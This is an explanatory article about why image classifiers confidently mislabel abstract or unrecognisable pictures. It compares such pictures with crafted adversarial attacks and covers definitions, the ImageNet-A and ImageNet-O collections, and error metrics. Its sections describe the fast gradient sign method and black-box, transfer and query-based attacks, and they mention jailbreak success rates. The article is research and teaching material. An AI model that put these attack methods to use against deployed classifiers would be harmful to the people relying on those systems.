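# Abstract and unrecognisable images that fool image classifiers without being designed as attacks

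## How an image classifier turns any picture into a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "chicken" and "dog", or the digits from 0 to 9. Nearly all classifiers are now neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The constants in that arithmetic are called weights, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network gives the right labels for a large set of pictures that people have already labelled. Once trained, the network gives a label to any picture with the right number of pixels, even an abstract painting or television static. In a better-known kind of failure, an attacker can compute a change to a photograph, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong label.

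### From pixels to scores

To a computer a picture is a list of numbers, one per pixel if the picture is grey and three per pixel (red, green, blue) if it is in colour. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, starts from about the smallest case there is: a grey picture of two by two pixels, and the labels cat, chicken and dog. Each label has four weights of its own, one per pixel, and a constant. The classifier multiplies every pixel value by the label's weight for that pixel, adds up the products and adds the constant. For label $j$ this gives

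$$o_j = w_{1j}x_1 + w_{2j}x_2 + w_{3j}x_3 + w_{4j}x_4 + b_j .$$

The result $o_j$ is the label's raw score, or logit, which can be any number, including a negative one. Using the same method to sort 28-by-28-pixel pictures into ten kinds of clothing takes 7,840 weights and ten constants.

A deep network computes logits from pixels through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer computes new numbers, called features, from those of the layer before. An early feature may be large where the picture has an edge or a patch of colour, and a later one may be large where it has something like fur. The last layer computes one weighted sum of the features for each label, as the toy classifier did with the pixels. These sums are the logits, and the network produces them for any picture, whatever it shows.

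Networks compute features in different ways. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, with the same weights at every position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. A vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a row of numbers, and repeatedly recomputes every row from a weighted mix of all the rows. It also has one extra row that belongs to no patch, and it classifies the picture from that row alone, as *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) describes. Both designs usually end in the same kind of output, a row of logits, so the difference between them matters less than one might expect for the argument about meaningless pictures.

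Three datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, according to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, which are small and in colour, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet has around 1.3 million training images, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), and its usual version has 1,000 labels.

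### From scores to probabilities

Logits are awkward to read, so the classifier converts them into probabilities with a function called softmax. It raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of them all:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}} .$$

Suppose a picture gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for chicken and 0 for dog. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their sum is 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for chicken and 0.09 for dog. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the label with the largest logit always has the largest probability.

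Subtracting 10 from all three logits gives −8, −9 and −10. This divides every exponential, and therefore their sum, by about 22,000, so the probabilities are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One might say that the picture with the original logits matched the cat weights fairly well, while the picture with the lower logits matched nothing well but came closest to cat. Softmax gives both pictures the same probabilities because it keeps the differences between scores and discards their overall level.

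In an ordinary classifier, the level of the logits need not measure how well the picture matches anything, because training compares the probabilities with the correct labels, and the probabilities do not depend on the level. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) call the level an "extra degree of freedom". They use the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits as a measure of how probable the picture itself is, up to an unknown constant. This number is 2.41 for the first row of logits above and −7.59 for the second. To give it that meaning, they changed the training so that it raises the number on real training pictures and lowers it on pictures sampled from the model.

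Dive into Deep Learning includes an exercise with a simpler way to make the probabilities reflect the overall level of the logits, which is to add a "neither" option whose score stays at 0. The new option gets a probability of about 0.08 when the other logits are 2, 1 and 0, and more than 0.999 when they are −8, −9 and −10.

### What the probability is a probability of

A closed-set classifier must give every input one label from a fixed list. Softmax builds in this constraint because the probabilities of the listed labels must sum to 1, which leaves no probability for anything else. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, identify the softmax layer as a significant part of the problem for this reason. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) also attributes the closed-set nature of deep networks to this normalisation.

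The confidence of a classifier is the probability it assigns to the label it chooses, 0.67 in the example. (Where an attacker wants one particular label, the confidence of interest is the probability of that target label.) It is tempting to read 0.67 as the probability that the picture shows a cat. At best it is the probability that the picture shows a cat given that it shows a cat, a chicken or a dog. For a picture $x$ the two are related by

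$$P(\text{cat} \mid x) = P(\text{cat} \mid \text{listed}, x) \times P(\text{listed} \mid x),$$

where "listed" means that the picture shows exactly one thing on the list. Softmax supplies an estimate of the first factor only. For a photograph of a teapot the second factor is close to 0, so the product is close to 0 too, however large the first factor may be. And since every training picture does show something listed, the second factor equals 1 throughout training, and the examples contain no information about when it would be anything else.

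A classifier can give one label a high probability even when the picture fits none of its labels. For a picture of a teapot, the formula allows three nearly equal logits, which would give each label a probability of about a third, but doesn't require them. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the exponential grows so fast that small additions to the logits change the probabilities a great deal, and that an even spread on unfamiliar input is uncommon. Tripling the logits in the example, to 6, 3 and 0, raises the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.95. Training also pushes the probabilities away from an even spread. It usually minimises a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, and Dive into Deep Learning notes that this loss keeps falling after the classifier has got a picture right. If the classifier already labels every training picture correctly, scaling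 up all the weights of the last layer lowers the loss further without changing any label.

Confidence can be high even on ordinary pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers call a classifier calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, and modern networks often are not. Hendrycks and Gimpel looked at test images that their classifiers had mislabelled, all of which had a correct label on the classifier's list, and found a mean confidence of 86% for MNIST and 80% for CIFAR-10.

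Confidence is still useful, though it is much better for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct than for measuring that likelihood. In the same experiments, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake about 97% of the time on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) remarks that confidence is the only measure of uncertainty most neural networks provide. That is a good part of why so many experiments report it.

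### How an attacker uses the same machinery

A crafted perturbation is a small change to a photograph, computed to make a classifier give a wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe that takes one line, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights of the network and $J$ the training cost. In the example above, the cost is 0.41 if the picture really shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a dog. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each number in the picture, how fast the cost would rise if that number increased slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights and lower the cost, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The sign function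 keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. Adding $\eta$ to $x$ gives the altered picture.

Such small steps can be enough because there are so many of them. Take a single weighted sum over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, and suppose for illustration that every weight has size 0.01. If each number moves by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01, or about 10.5. If the same steps go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply to them. With $\epsilon$ at 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph.

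Their measured error rates come from the smaller datasets:

| Classifier and test set | Step size $\epsilon$ | Wrong labels | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (a kind of deep network), MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The confidences for the two maxout networks are averages over the images they misclassified. The MNIST step is visible, at a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. The single-layer classifier has no hidden features, so the attack does not require a deep network.

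As written, the method is untargeted. It lowers the probability of the correct label, and any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a label that the attacker chose in advance. To make the method targeted, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for that label falls. Targeted attacks are harder because only one of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels counts as success. An attacker can also do without a photograph and search for an unrecognisable pattern that gets a confident label, which is called a fooling image.

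Attacks also differ in what the attacker has to know. The fast gradient sign method requires the network's weights to compute the gradient directly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, therefore classes it as a white-box attack, one that assumes full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to query the system, as a customer of an online image-labelling service can. The attacker submits one image per query and gets back a label, sometimes with the confidences. By submitting many slightly different images, the attacker can work out which changes help to fool the classifier. NIST calls such attacks the most practical. Between white-box and black-box attacks it places a range of gray-box attacks, such as those by someone who knows the network's design but not its weights.

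An attacker sometimes does not even need to query the target network, because an example crafted against one network often fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues made examples against a deep maxout network and gave them to a separate single-layer classifier. When both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. An attacker can therefore craft examples on a substitute network, provided that it resembles the target closely enough.

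In all of these cases, someone wants a wrong answer and uses information from a classifier, either the target or a stand-in, to get it. A painting of coloured rectangles or a picture from a camera with a faulty sensor is made without that goal or that information. The classifier still passes these pictures through the same layers, and softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the listed labels. Can the classifier mislabel them as often, and with as much confidence, as pictures that an attacker computed?

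## What makes an example adversarial: intent, search, closeness or error

Whether an adversarial example can exist without anyone designing it as an attack depends more on the definition than on any experiment. Some researchers call an image an adversarial example only if an attacker made it, which rules out undesigned ones. Others count any image that a classifier misclassifies with high confidence, and by that definition every imperfect classifier probably has many. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) notes that the term has no precise definition.

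### The rival definitions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They took an image $x$ that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network give that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the legal range. The exact problem is hard to solve for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with an optimisation routine. For every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that people could hardly tell from the original.

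An adversarial example in this sense is close to a correctly labelled image and was found by searching. The search matters a great deal. In one experiment, a small network labelled every MNIST training image correctly. Computed changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it mislabel all of them. Random noise with a typical size of 0.1 made it mislabel none, and noise of 0.3 made it mislabel only 5%.

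Later definitions added intent. Goodfellow and colleagues described small but "intentionally worst-case" changes that produce a wrong answer with high confidence. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly in a way intended to cause a misclassification. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still combines closeness and intent, defining an adversarial example as a small, well-crafted perturbation of a natural example, intended to produce a wrong output.

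OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as any input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", dropping the earlier requirement that it be close to a clean image. Goodfellow, who helped write this definition and reports that he coined the term, defends it in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He says that the attacker need not start from a clean image or keep the change small. For his example, he looked for a strange context that would fool a model and photographed an apple in a mesh bag. A vision model tagged the photograph only as "material". His family could tell that it showed fruit, and apple was their best guess. He counts the photograph as an adversarial example even though he altered no pixels.

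He adds that the attacker does not have to succeed. If only successful attempts counted, every classifier would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples by definition, and nobody could use that rate to compare defences. This seems right to me as a point about measurement, but it oddly implies that a classifier can label an adversarial example correctly.

In an earlier article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow used the term more narrowly, for real examples that someone has modified slightly. He used "rubbish class examples" for images that belong to no class but that a model confidently assigns to one. Part of the case for the broader usage comes from Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), who wanted to make images that would mislead people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. If an adversarial example had to look unchanged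 to a person, nobody could make one that worked on people.

Other researchers call an example adversarial without requiring an attacker. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) use the term for unedited photographs that classifiers get wrong. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, explain that these images are called adversarial because models confidently misclassify them, although no adversary explicitly crafted them. This explanation leaves confident error as the defining feature. Hendrycks and his colleagues retain some role for intent, since they quote the OpenAI definition and observe that someone may *choose* real images adversarially, in which case the intent belongs to the person who collects the photographs.

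### Four properties that come apart

Much of the disagreement comes from running together four properties that an image can have independently:

| Image | Its maker meant to deceive a classifier | A classifier guided the making or choosing | People cannot recognise what it shows | No listed label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a crafted perturbation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Apple in a mesh bag, photographed to fool a model | Yes | Not necessarily | Almost | No, if "apple" is listed |
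| Pattern evolved to get a confident label | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unedited photograph kept because a network got it wrong | No | Yes | No | No |
| Handwritten digit under heavy random noise | No | No | Almost | No |
| Photograph of a teapot, given to a classifier of cats, chickens and dogs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drip painting | No | No | Yes | Usually |
| Television static | No | No | Yes | Usually |

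Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, yet a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. An image can therefore be nearly unrecognisable and still have a correct label, which a classifier may assign.

The drip painting is harder to place than the table suggests. Most people recognise it as a painting but cannot say what it depicts, which is what matters when the labels are names of objects. If "abstract painting" were added to the list, the same image would have a correct label, and so would static if "static" were added. Whether an image is classless therefore depends on the list of labels, and an image that is classless for one classifier may be an easy case for another.

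An image's pixels don't show the intent behind it. Suppose a badly tuned television produces a frame of static, and a thief generates an identical frame in the hope of unlocking a stolen phone. A classifier computes the same output for both, but under the OpenAI definition only the thief's frame is an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accept this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, requiring only that an adversary supplied the input. That makes sense in security, where the point is to work out what an opponent might do, but it is less helpful for explaining why a classifier answers as it does.

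Evolved patterns come from a search, but the intent behind the search can vary. A program makes random variations on a picture, keeps the ones that raise the classifier's confidence, and repeats. The person running it may want to expose a flaw in the classifier or may just want unusual art, and the resulting pattern could be the same.

Search is probably the property that matters most when comparing undesigned images with attacks. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's classifier amounts to a fixed source of images. The defender can collect samples from it and train a new classifier on them. Static and paintings already hanging in museums are such sources. An attacker who searches against the new classifier gets new images, so the defender's samples go out of date. A high error rate on static could therefore be much easier to fix than an equally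 high error rate under attack.

### Photographs chosen for a network's mistakes

The most awkward case is a photograph that nobody designed but that someone kept because a network misclassified it. Hendrycks and colleagues built two collections of such photographs.

To build ImageNet-A, the researchers picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out classes that invite excusable mistakes. They downloaded photographs that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had labelled or tagged, and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. To get a variety of mistakes, they kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as one between Persian cats and lynxes. Finally, they picked by hand, from the remaining photographs,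 clear images that belonged to a single class.

For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter reduced these to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions to 1,452, and hand selection to 80, or about one in a thousand (they say they could have picked hundreds more with more time). The users' labels were not fully reliable and some photographs were unclear, so people had to make the final selection. For the same reasons, the first step does not show that ResNet-50 fails on 11% of dragonfly photographs.

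The filter worked much like an attacker's optimisation. An attacker searches the possible changes to one photograph, while Hendrycks and his co-authors searched many existing photographs. Both searches produce images that a particular network classifies very badly, and its accuracy on them is a poor guide to how often it fails on other images. A newly trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 2.17% of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

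The more informative scores come from networks that weren't used in the filtering. DenseNet-121 got about 2%, ResNet-152 about 6%, and the best convolutional network 22.4%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer from 2020, got 28.2%. The team estimated that the graduate students who worked on the collection got roughly 90%. Different network designs evidently shared many of ResNet-50's mistakes, because otherwise the other networks would have done nearly as well as they do on ordinary photographs. All these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to how current classifiers perform.

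Training against crafted perturbations did not help. A ResNet-50 trained to be less sensitive to small changes scored 1.68%, slightly below the ordinary one. This is one comparison on one collection, but it suggests that resisting small computed changes and coping with odd photographs are at least partly different skills. (Texture is one proposed explanation for the mistakes on ImageNet-A, and Hoak and colleagues argue for it.)

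The second collection, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 photographs of things that are not among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Hendrycks and his co-authors took a much larger version of ImageNet, removed the 1,000 listed classes, kept the photographs that ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, and again picked clear ones by hand. Some show a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks somewhat like a triceratops, one of the listed classes. These photographs are classless inputs, although people can see what they show.

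Accuracy can't be used to score classifiers on ImageNet-O, because every answer is wrong. The test instead measures how well low confidence separates ImageNet-O photographs from ordinary ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Perfect separation would score 100%, and guessing would score about 16.7%, the share of ImageNet-O photographs in the mixture. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and DeiT-base 24.8%. The filter again accounts for part of the result, because it kept photographs that had been classified with high confidence. ImageNet-O shows that confidently mislabelled photographs of things outside the label list exist, and that other networks also have trouble with them. Measuring how common they are would require unfiltered photographs.

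### Why an attacker need not start from a photograph

Gilmer and colleagues object to the closeness requirement on practical grounds. In nearly every paper they surveyed on defending against small perturbations, the attacker starts with a random image from the dataset and can change it only by a limited amount. They tried to find a real system whose attackers would have to follow these rules.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom an attacker may have. The most constrained attacker must make changes that people cannot detect. A freer one may change an image in any way that preserves its content. For example, someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture oddly because viewers will put up with it. Others may submit anything that doesn't look suspicious, such as a face in disguise, or anything that carries a required message, such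 as an advertisement a spammer has created from scratch as an image. The freest may submit anything at all, like the thief with the phone. Gilmer and colleagues found convincing examples of every kind of attacker except the most constrained.

The best-known example used to motivate research on small perturbations is an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every classifier. Wind can also knock signs over, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

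They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified images and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. Any classifier with a non-zero error rate is vulnerable to it. People did something like this for fun with a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog, and fooled it with a granola bar and a traffic cone. Goodfellow notes that a real attacker can send the same input every time, so an attacker who finds one such mistake can keep using it. If a classifier mislabelled 1% of some kind of undesigned image in a useful way, an attacker would need to search only once, which would take about a hundred tries on average.

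To test how far protection against small changes extends, they took the leading defence for MNIST at the time, built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defended network misclassified every image. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network's weights and produced an error after a median of six queries.

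Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, uses it to dispute his colleagues' suggestion that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant, and that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks. For a given step size, the fast gradient sign method yields one altered image per photograph, a single point with no volume, but most undefended networks are very likely to get that image wrong. If he is right, a classifier could mislabel nearly all static without being any easier to attack than one that mislabels none, provided the attacker has no use for the labels that static gets.

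Goodfellow also has a better argument for using small perturbations than the stop sign. Scoring a classifier on a new image requires knowing the right answer, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. A slightly altered picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda, so it keeps its original label. Elsayed and colleagues also reuse labels this way, and they remark that it is philosophically difficult to say what the real class is when an image is not a picture of a real object. Goodfellow calls the small-perturbation game a toy, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security. On this view, closeness to the original image makes scoring easier but is not part of what makes an input adversarial.

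### When an undesigned adversarial example is a contradiction

OpenAI, Goodfellow, and Gilmer and colleagues define adversarial examples by intent, so "an adversarial example not designed as an attack" is a contradiction under their definition, no matter how many classifiers an image fools or how confidently they mislabel it. The same holds for definitions that require both intent and a small change.

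If a misclassified image only has to be close to a correctly labelled one to count as adversarial, then adversarial examples can arise without being designed. Finding one would be interesting because random noise so rarely produces them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe something similar in footage of a swimming alligator, where the predicted label jumps between frames and includes "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". But this definition is of little use for most abstract and unrecognisable images, since a drip painting, for example, is not a slightly altered version of another image.

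The existence of undesigned adversarial examples is a finding about classifiers only if a confident error is enough to make an example adversarial. For photographs that have a correct label, the finding is modest, because any confident mistake on a test set counts, and how often such mistakes happen is more interesting. The finding is weaker still for paintings and static. If none of the available labels is correct and the classifier has to pick one, it will be wrong every time, which is predictable without running it.

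## How to count errors on images that have no right answer

In an invented example, a researcher gives a classifier 200 abstract images that fit none of its labels and 200 photographs that an attacker has altered. The classifier mislabels all 200 abstract images, 90 with confidence above 0.5 and 30 with confidence above 0.9. It mislabels 190 of the altered photographs, 150 with confidence above 0.9.

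| Measure (invented data) | Abstract images | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong label with confidence above 0.5 | 45% | at least 75% |
| Wrong label with confidence above 0.9 | 15% | 75% |

The abstract images fool the classifier slightly more often than the attack does by the first measure, but the attack is five times as effective by the last. The choice of measure can also change the results on real data. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) used three methods to score the same eight attacks on three language models and got average success rates of 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%. The ranking of the attacks also depended on the scoring method.

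### Wrong labels and confident wrong labels

The forced-choice error rate is the share of inputs given a wrong label when the classifier may not decline. For $n$ inputs, let $w_i$ be 1 if the label of input $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i .$$

On classless images every answer counts as wrong ($w_i = 1$), so the error rate $E$ is 100% for an excellent network, a broken one and a program that always answers "cat". $E$ therefore can't show which classifier is better on these images, or whether static is harder for classifiers than drip paintings.

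The 95% error rate for the attacked photographs is an empirical result, because each photograph had a right label that the classifier could have given. A better defended classifier might have mislabelled only 40%. Researchers can therefore use the error rate to compare two classifiers, or two attacks on one classifier, provided the alterations are too small to change the right label.

$E$ is still a coarse measure, because confusing one breed of dog with a similar breed adds as much to it as confusing a dog with a teapot. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, looked at adversarial examples that transferred from one model to another. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was among the five that the model had ranked highest for the unaltered photograph. Many successful attacks may therefore only make the model confuse similar classes.

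The confident-error rate adds a threshold $t$. If $c_i$ is the classifier's confidence on input $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i > t] .$$

When images belong to no class, the error rate at threshold $t$ is the share of them that the classifier labels with confidence above $t$. A classifier that spreads its probabilities evenly across the classes on such images can bring this rate down to zero. The rate therefore reflects how the classifier behaves, and it can be used to compare abstract images with attacked photographs.

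The sum includes all $n$ inputs, even those that the classifier gets right. Some papers instead report the mean confidence over mistakes alone, which can make a weak attack look strong. An attack that changed one label in 200, with confidence 0.99, would have a mean confidence of 99%.

The confident-error rate is less reliable for comparing classifiers, because their confidences may be on different scales. Shrinking all of a classifier's logits by the same factor can lower $C(0.9)$ even though the classifier has learned nothing new about unfamiliar pictures.

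*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that uses a related notion, the "confident mistake". A model must answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, using any rule its makers choose. It loses if an attacker finds one image that every human judge calls a bird and the model calls a bicycle, or the reverse. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers require 80% accuracy on a set of clean images. They also exclude any image that the judges disagree on or find unclear, so a model could label every drip painting "bird" and still win.

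### Measures that don't need a right answer

The targeted success rate is the share of inputs that get a label $\ell_i$ chosen in advance. With $\hat y_i$ for the label that the classifier gives,

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = \ell_i] .$$

This formula works equally well for photographs and static, but static isn't made with a target label in mind, so a researcher has to pick one. If the researcher picks targets at random from 1,000 labels, the expected success rate is exactly 0.1%, because each image gets one label and that label matches one possible target in a thousand. Like the 100% above, this rate follows from arithmetic and doesn't measure anything about the classifier. It does provide a baseline for judging attacks. An attack that gets its chosen label 10% of the time succeeds a hundred times as often as images made without a target.

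The average can hide one label that a classifier gives to nearly all static, which would make static an excellent attack for anyone who wanted that label. (For fooling images, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, count the share of target labels reached within a limit on queries, which is not a share of images.)

Two further measures come from work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Both use ordinary photographs to decide what counts as high confidence. For the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, the researcher finds the threshold $\tau$ that 95% of ordinary photographs exceed, and then counts how many of $m$ outside images exceed it as well:

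$$\text{FPR}_{95} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[c_i > \tau] .$$

"Positive" here means accepted as ordinary, so a false positive is an outside image that is wrongly accepted. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both use this measure. To extend the invented example, suppose that 190 of 200 ordinary photographs get confidence above 0.4, and so do 110 of the 200 abstract images. The false-positive rate is then 55%. For classless images, this is the same as the confident-error rate at 0.4. The only difference is that the researcher sets the threshold from the photographs' scores instead of choosing it freely.

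The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, needs no threshold. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves through all its possible values. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary photograph gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen outside image, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{ordinary}} > c_{\text{outside}}) + \tfrac12 P(c_{\text{ordinary}} = c_{\text{outside}}) .$$

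If three photographs get confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two paintings get 0.7 and 0.3, the photograph has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same measure to compare correct answers with mistakes. Unlike the area under the precision-recall curve, the measure used for ImageNet-O, the AUROC does not depend on the proportion of outside images.

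AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A classifier that gave every photograph 0.999 and every painting 0.99 would have a perfect AUROC and a false-positive rate of zero, but its confident-error rate on the paintings at a threshold of 0.9 would be 100%. A good AUROC therefore means that some threshold would separate the two groups, but the threshold a user has chosen may not.

Both measures can compare classifiers, since each classifier's own photographs set its scale, and can compare different kinds of outside image on one classifier. They are less suited to attacked photographs because neither formula contains $w_i$. An attacked photograph that the classifier still labels correctly with high confidence therefore counts as a false positive. On such photographs the measures show whether low confidence reveals the attack, but not whether the attack works.

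### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should test undesigned images and attacks on the same classifier, at the same threshold. They also have to check that the undesigned images really don't belong to any of the classifier's classes. ImageNet's labels include "maze", "quilt", "window screen" and "brain coral", and an abstract pattern may fit one of these rather well. Asking several people to compare each image with the list of labels, and keeping only the images they agree fit none of them, would deal with most such cases.

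Ordinary photographs are needed as a baseline, because classifiers make mistakes on those too. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018), Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabelled 22.3% of photographs when they were unaltered and 27.0% under a typical pattern of random noise, so the noise added only 4.7 percentage points. The baseline should resemble the test images in other respects as well. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) found that classifiers mislabelled 72.9% of computer-generated pictures made from words associated with failures. The right comparison is with pictures generated from randomly chosen words, of which classifiers mislabelled 29.3%.

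Many attack papers account for the classifier's baseline errors by leaving out photographs it already gets wrong. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) includes this exclusion in its formula for an attack's success rate. The same exclusion can't be applied to static, because static has no correct label.

Their formula also has optional limits on the number of queries and on the size of the change, and they show that papers differ in which limits they apply. Against Inception v3, an attack called Square had a reported success rate of 92.2%, and one called ZO-ADMM had a reported rate of 98% or 100% (the paper gives both figures). But Square's task was harder, because a success counted only if the altered image stayed within a fixed distance of the original. ZO-ADMM had no such limit.

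The number of tries can matter even more. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to attacks on language models. They criticise a comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, because the first had 392 tries per request and the second had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

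An attacker who submits 1,000 versions of a photograph and keeps the best has had 1,000 chances to fool the classifier, whereas a painting submitted once has had one. A researcher comparing the two should report the number of attempts or allow the same number for each. Collectors should also report how many images they searched, because ten paintings that a classifier confidently calls "jellyfish" mean little if someone went through 10,000 to find them.

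For the same reason, the sample should not consist of images chosen because classifiers got them wrong, as the images in ImageNet-A were. A better sample would be a random draw from a source fixed in advance, such as every abstract painting in one museum's catalogue.

### Giving both sides a right answer

Attacked photographs have correct labels, while abstract images don't. A researcher can remove this difference by faintly overlaying a pattern that wasn't designed to fool the classifier on labelled photographs, which keep their labels. As a control, the researcher overlays a pattern that was designed to fool it on the same photographs, at equal strength. The classifier can then be right or wrong about both sets, so its error rate is informative even when it must always choose a label.

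Co and colleagues supply the undesigned half. They used Perlin noise, which film-makers use to generate natural-looking textures. They drew 1,000 patterns with random settings and laid each one over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing no colour value by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. For a set $X$ of photographs and a pattern $s$, the error rate is

$$U(s) = \frac{|\{x \in X : \hat y(x+s) \neq y(x)\}|}{|X|} ,$$

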